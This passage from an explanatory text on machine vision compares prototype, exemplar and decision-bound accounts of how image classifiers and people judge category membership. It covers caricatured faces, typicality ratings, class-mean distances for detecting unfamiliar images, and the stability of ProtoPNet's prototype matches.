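Face recognition researchers have run a similar test to the exaggerated cat, but with control over the amount of exaggeration. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2018) used 3D scans of 140 heads. A computer model describes each head as the average head plus that person's differences from it. Multiplying the differences by 1.25 gives a caricature, and multiplying them by 0.25 gives a face close to the average. The researchers made five versions of each head, from 25% to 125%, and rendered each version from five angles under two kinds of lighting, for a total of 7,000 images.

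They passed these images through a network trained on 5.7 million photographs of about 58,000 people. Face-recognition systems usually judge two images to show the same person if the cosine between their feature vectors is high. By this measure, the network told people apart better the more exaggerated their faces were. Caricatures of different people were less similar to one another than the accurate faces were, while each caricature remained very similar to the accurate face of the same person. Faces at 25% and 50% formed groups of different people who shared an angle, lighting and sex.

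This favours the distinctive-feature view, since a person's differences from other people identify them. However, Hill and colleagues compared pairs of images and didn't measure a class score, so they didn't show that a caricature of Anna gets a higher score for "Anna" than an accurate picture does. A 25% exaggeration is also mild compared with the cat's enormous ears.

In their two-dimensional maps of the feature space, the caricatures of a person lay in the middle of that person's images, which neither view would lead us to expect. The caricatures varied less with angle and lighting than the accurate faces did. If this pattern holds in the full feature space, a rule based on distance from the person's mean feature vector might also favour the caricature, even though it looks exaggerated.

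### Scores that predict typicality

The evidence so far comes from images that networks are rarely given. On ordinary photographs, network scores follow human typicality ratings fairly well. In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) collected 16 new photographs for each of eight ImageNet classes, such as bananas, pillows and teapots. They asked thirty people to rate how well each picture fitted their idea of the category, then compared the average ratings with the scores of three networks.

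The rank correlation between people's typicality ratings and the probability the network gave the right class averaged 0.67 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. Logits did about equally well. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters had a correlation of 0.92, so the networks captured much of what people agree on, but not all of it. An older classifier built on hand-designed features reached only 0.28, which shows that not every classifier predicts typicality well.

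Lake and colleagues then averaged the activations of each class's 1,300 training images and scored a new photograph by the angle between its activations and this average. In the top layer, the scores' correlation with people's ratings was again 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet. Correlations were lower in earlier layers.

A score without a peak can predict typicality as well as closeness to an average does, probably because the spread of real photographs is lopsided. In a perfectly symmetrical class, the score wouldn't agree with closeness to the mean at all, because for every high-scoring cat beyond the mean there would be a low-scoring cat equally far short of it. In real photographs, hidden ears, an odd pose or a confusing background can all weaken the evidence for "cat", while few photographs show a cat with three times the usual evidence. Less typical images therefore mostly get lower scores,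 as the cat with rounder ears does in the table. The exaggerated cat is less typical but scores higher, and photographs like that are rare.

Lake and colleagues treat a class's final-layer weights as its prototype and the logit as an image's similarity to that prototype. They suggest that learning 1,000 prototypes may be easier than learning 499,500 rules, one for each pair of ImageNet classes. But a linear final layer needs only 1,000 sets of weights whether they describe prototypes or distinctive features, because the rule for each pair is the difference between the two classes' weights.

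People's ratings and the networks' scores sometimes differed. For teapots, the correlations were only between 0.07 and 0.38. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, while OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as high. People may have had an ideal banana in mind rather than an average one. They also rated bed pillows as more typical than decorative cushions, and OverFeat did the opposite, perhaps because ImageNet's training set contains few bed pillows. Both differences would be expected if the network depends on the average of its training images, but also if it learned whatever features were common in them.

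Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, propose a typicality score that combines a class average with weights for the importance of each feature. With f_j for the value of feature j, μ_j for its average among typical members of the class and ω_j for its importance,

distance = |ω_1|·|f_1 − μ_1| + … + |ω_m|·|f_m − μ_m|

If we use Fisher's weights as the importances and the average cat's features as the averages, the cat with enormous ears gets a distance of 2.67 × 6, or 16, and the average cat gets 0. The same weights that led to the most confident classification for the cat with enormous ears now make it the least typical in the table. Calculating this distance requires the class average as well as the weights, and somebody has to decide beforehand which members are typical.

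### Using class means to detect unfamiliar images

Detecting unfamiliar images provides a larger test of whether closeness to class means carries information that logits miss. A network trained on animals and vehicles will still assign one of its labels to a picture of a kitchen, so engineers want a warning that the image is unfamiliar. One common method measures the Mahalanobis distance (distance in units of the classes' spread) from a new image to the nearest class mean and treats a large distance as a warning.

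*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares this method with many others. The table shows the percentage chance that a score ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%. The ImageNet figures are averages over a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 78.1 | 80.3 | 90.0 |
| Largest probability | 80.8 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
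| Distance to the nearest class mean | 80.2 | 66.9 | 88.1 |
| The same, with feature vectors scaled to length one | 87.8 | 82.8 | 90.8 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 83.4 | 78.4 | 91.8 |
| MahaVar | 88.6 | 83.8 | 91.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the basic distance to the class means did much worse than the logits. When all feature vectors were scaled to the same length, it beat the largest logit on all three datasets. The choice of distance measure then made little difference. On ImageNet, straight-line distance reached 87.4. Comparing images with individual training images, as an exemplar model would, worked best on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, it did better than the basic distance to the class means but worse than the scaled version.

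MahaVar adds a term for how much an image's distances to the different class means vary. Under complete neural collapse with C classes, a familiar image has a squared distance of 0 from its own mean and the same squared distance, K², from each of the others. The variance of these C numbers is

(C − 1)·K⁴/C²

An image at the global mean is equally far from all the class means, so the variance of those distances is zero. But the variance term alone reached only 59.9 on ImageNet, so most of the information is in the distance to the nearest mean.

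These results support the claim that class means describe where a network puts familiar images. They also show that the final layer doesn't use all of that information, because an unfamiliar image can lie far from every mean and still get a high logit. Using the distances requires computing them separately after training, and the advantage of doing so depends on the network. On ResNet-50 alone, some methods that adjust the activations and then use the logits did slightly better than MahaVar, but they failed badly on the transformers.

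### People's categories in a network's feature space

Psychologists have also used networks to study whether people rely on prototypes. Battleday and colleagues analysed 302,778 decisions in which people had to label one of 2,037 small CIFAR-10 photographs as "bird" or "plane". The photographs were hard to classify, so people often disagreed. The researchers took feature vectors for these images from three layers of a small network, then fitted prototype and exemplar models to the people's choices.

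Battleday and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that a prototype model did best overall and an exemplar model did best on the network's most abstract features. In the full 2017 paper, an exemplar model that could weight the features did best instead, and several prototype models came close. The evidence for either theory is therefore weaker than the abstract alone suggests.

The name "prototype model" also covers several different models here. The version closest to the nearest-mean rule, with straight-line distance to the actual means, predicted people's choices less well than the network's own probabilities did. Two of the most successful "prototype" models fitted a flat boundary to the human choices instead of computing category means. Maddox and Ashby would call these decision-bound models. Another used the real means but adjusted the importance of each feature separately for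 birds and planes.

The study provides little evidence about how the network itself classifies, whichever model fits best. The fitted models described how people divide up a space in which the network supplied only the coordinates of each photograph. The network's own probabilities, used as a baseline, had a correlation of 0.67 with the proportion of people choosing each label. The ceiling was 0.77, based on how consistent people were.

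Battleday and colleagues warn that their features may favour prototypes, because the network had learned to arrange birds and planes so that a simple boundary would separate them. In the deepest layer, the similarity of two feature vectors also accounted for only 12% of the variation in people's ratings of how alike two pictures were.

Inbar and Golan addressed both problems by using typicality judgements instead of forced choices and taking features from five vision transformers, only one of which was trained mainly to classify. They analysed data on 785 categories, in which people saw five photographs from one category and picked the most and least typical. For each network, the researchers fitted a prototype model, an exemplar model and a linear decision-bound model to labelled photographs, then used their scores to predict people's picks.

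This is a better test of whether the average member ranks highest, because the prototype model's score peaks at the mean, unlike the decision-bound model's. The most accurate combination was the prototype model with features from the image classifier. It predicted both picks correctly 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and a ceiling of 32.75% set by agreement between people. Its lead over the other combinations wasn't consistently significant, so the result only weakly favours prototypes.

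The decision-bound models were clearly the best at assigning photographs to the right class, so the rule that labels images most accurately may not best match people's sense of a good example. In simulations, all 15 combinations made different predictions, so a larger set of judgements might distinguish them.

### Networks that compare images with stored cases

Some engineers build the comparison into the network, partly so that people can see why it chose a label. The best-known design is the Prototypical Part Network, or ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe how it works. Convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. Each class has several prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind. For a region z and a prototype p at distance d = ‖z −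 p‖, the similarity is

s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

where ε is a small positive number. The similarity is highest when d is zero and falls towards zero as d grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity anywhere in the image, and a final layer combines these values into class scores. An extra copy of a bird's head can't raise the similarity to a head prototype beyond what the best single match gives, unlike the repeated patterns that fooled AlexNet.

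At the end of training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the feature vector of the nearest region in a training image of the same class. The prototypes therefore represent parts of real photographs and, despite their name, are closer to exemplars than to averages. The network can show a user the stored part and the matching region side by side.

The distance claim holds for each part of such a network, but only in feature space. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on 200 bird species and changed the pixels of correctly classified photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The predicted species stayed the same, but the region that best matched a prototype of a bird's head could move to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. So two regions can be close in feature space without looking alike.

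The reverse also happened without any attack, when images that look nearly the same to people got very different similarity scores. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the images of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint marks, and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. They then tested these networks on photographs of the 100 species with and without compression. Without it, similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and accuracy fell too. The marks had separated half of the species from the other half during training, so the networks stored them too. A user looking at the matched pictures would see two birds' heads and couldn't tell that the compression mattered.

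Hoffmann and colleagues present these results as a reason for caution but still think prototype networks are useful. Adversarial training and more varied training images made the comparisons more stable but reduced accuracy somewhat.
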